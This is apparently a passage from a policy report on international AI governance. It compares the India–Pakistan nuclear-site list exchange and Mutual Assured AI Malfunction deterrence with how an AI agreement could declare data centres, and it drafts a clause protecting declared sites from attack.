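The agreement under which India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear assets entered into force in January 1991, and the first exchange took place a year later. *India and Pakistan Exchange Lists of Nuclear Assets* (Husain, 2026) reports that the exchange on 1 January 2026 was the 35th in a row. It followed serious fighting between the two countries in May 2025.

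Mehmood, whose study predates that fighting, found no verified case since 1988 of either country attacking the other's nuclear sites or planning to. During the fighting, rumours spread that India had hit a nuclear site in Pakistan. India denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no release of radiation.

The lists reveal less than the treaty's wording suggests. Only the 1999 lists have become public, and they gave coordinates in degrees and minutes but left out seconds. Mehmood calculates that, with other deliberate imprecision, a site could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of up to 6 kilometres. He also argues that each country may leave sites off its list without breaking the agreement. That is a generous reading, since the text obliges each country to declare "its nuclear installations and facilities" and states no exceptions, but neither government has publicly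 accused the other of a violation. The agreement provides no inspections to check whether the lists are complete. India rejected a clause on regular contacts because it suspected that Pakistan would use it to introduce inspections.

It is hard to tell how much the agreement contributed to this record. Toby Dalton, a nuclear policy analyst, argued in 2019 that it had become mostly symbolic. On this view, each side refrains from attacking because it fears retaliation, and satellites have made the lists unnecessary. Mehmood replies that both armed forces use the coordinates to identify which places to exclude from their plans, but he presumes this because the plans are secret. *Through the Sands of Time*, a paper from the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, attributes the agreement's survival to its narrow focus and modest aims.

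Other critics fear that an aggressor could use the lists for a surprise first strike. More than three decades of exchanges without a verified attack count against that fear, whatever the reason for the restraint. However, an AI agreement would differ in several ways:

- A safety authority could not let Firm D leave a data centre off its declaration, because the authority would then miss any training done there.
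- Imprecise coordinates would not hide Firm D's building. Anyone with satellite images could search 113 square kilometres for a site that draws 70 megawatts.
- An attack on a reactor can spread radiation across a border, possibly back into the attacker's own territory. An attack on a data centre does not, so an attacker has less to fear.

Data centres are economic assets that civilians depend on. India and Pakistan have agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. India proposed extending that agreement to cities and economic targets in 1994 and again in 1998, and Pakistan refused both times. Pakistan has weaker conventional forces and relies on the threat of hitting such targets to deter India. A state with weak AI companies might likewise refuse to protect its rival's data centres so that it can keep threatening them.

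### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists think that AI projects should remain open to attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed close to an AI system that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. Because each state knows this, none tries to build such a system.

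The threatened measures escalate from spying to covert sabotage of training runs, then to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally to physical strikes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They also favour some transparency, including inspections, so that states don't attack each other's ordinary AI services by mistake.

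In such a world, declaring a site could make it safer or put it in danger. Suppose Firm D declares its 100,000 H100-equivalents, and inspectors confirm that the chips are used only to answer customers' questions. A rival state that had feared a secret project would then have less reason to interfere. But suppose the declaration shows that one customer has rented every chip for a training run. The run would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days, so a rival that considered the model dangerous would know where to strike and roughly how long it had. Critics of the Indian and Pakistani lists similarly worry that a state might strike before its chance to do so passes.

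Whether a rival attacks a declared run depends largely on whether the rival has another way to stop it. If the agreement allows an inspection within days and a pause while inspectors work, the rival gains little from a strike. If the rival can only read the declaration and complain, disclosure may make an attack more likely. A drafter who wants prompt reports of large runs should therefore include a quick procedure for challenging those runs.

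An unconditional promise not to attack is incompatible with this kind of deterrence, which depends on the threat remaining real. The two could coexist if the promise covered only sites that complied with the agreement. The MIRI draft contains a version of this compromise by permitting Protective Actions against states that try to build superintelligence. A state could claim a violation as a pretext for attack, so someone other than the would-be attacker has to decide whether a site has complied.

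Iran did not claim to be stopping a dangerous AI project, so its strikes do little to test the theory. The theory assumes that states can tell which projects are close to success. Without inspections, they would often have to guess from chip purchases and electricity use.

### Clauses that protect site information

American chemical-safety rules show how an authority can let people read sensitive information without making it easy to collect. Companies that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals must estimate how many people a worst-case accident could harm. In 1999 Congress stopped the government from posting these estimates online, because officials feared that terrorists would use them to choose targets. People can still read them on paper in federal reading rooms, where they may take notes on up to ten plants a month but not make copies. This limit lets residents check nearby plants,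 but someone would need years to rank every plant in the country by possible deaths.

The clause below separates the names of companies from facts that would help an attacker. It is drafted for an agreement between states that have each written the companies' duties into their own law.

> The public register gives each covered company's legal name, roles and contact office, but names no individual and gives no site. The Authority keeps the location and capacity of each declared site in a separate annex and logs every reading of it. An inspector may read only the entries needed for an assigned inspection. Inspectors read detailed descriptions of safeguards at the company's premises, take no copies away, and report to the Authority whether the safeguards meet the required standard. No party may attack, sabotage or break into a declared site, physically or through a computer network, or help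 anyone else to do so. The tribunal may suspend this protection if it finds that a site is being used for a prohibited training run and the responsible party has not stopped the run within seven days. Anyone who holds part of the annex must keep it encrypted on a system with no internet connection and must report a suspected leak to the Authority within 24 hours. The Authority must then warn the affected companies immediately.

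Under paragraph 1, the public would see Firms A, B and D. If the authority delayed Firm C's entry because of the risk of theft, it should set an end date. Otherwise, Firm C would have a reason to ask for an extension every year.

Paragraph 2 prevents one careless inspector from losing the whole annex, but the authority's own copy remains an attractive target. The authority could reduce that risk by storing each country's entries separately, under keys that no single employee holds. Separate storage would make it slower to add up computing power across several countries, so the authority might keep capacity figures in a second file without addresses.

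Paragraph 3 also has a drawback. If inspectors take no copies away, a second team can't easily check the first team's judgment. Firm A might also pass an inspection and then weaken its safeguards. The firm should have to keep the documents unchanged for several years, so that later inspectors can compare them with what they find.

The India–Pakistan agreement does not mention cyberattacks, and Mehmood recommends a separate agreement to cover them. Paragraph 4 mentions them because a remote attack on a data centre may be cheaper and easier to deny than a drone strike. Like the India–Pakistan agreement, paragraph 4 protects a declared site whether its use is civilian or military. Otherwise an attacker could argue, as Iran did, that a commercial data centre was supporting an army. Armed forces may object to protecting each other's computing, and the parties might have to settle for excluding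 sites that serve only the military from protection.

Suspension of protection by the tribunal would not make a strike lawful, because the UN Charter's general ban on force would still apply. It would mainly remove an extra promise and put pressure on the state concerned. Some governments will want a stronger remedy, and others will refuse to sign if the text appears to permit attacks.

A no-attack clause binds only the states that join. If Firm D built a data centre in the Gulf and Iran stayed outside the agreement, paragraph 4 would not prohibit Iran from attacking it with drones. After the March strikes, Amazon advised its customers in the region to move their work elsewhere. Firm D could protect its own customers in advance by keeping backup copies of their work in another region, and the authority should also keep backup copies of the annex in another region.
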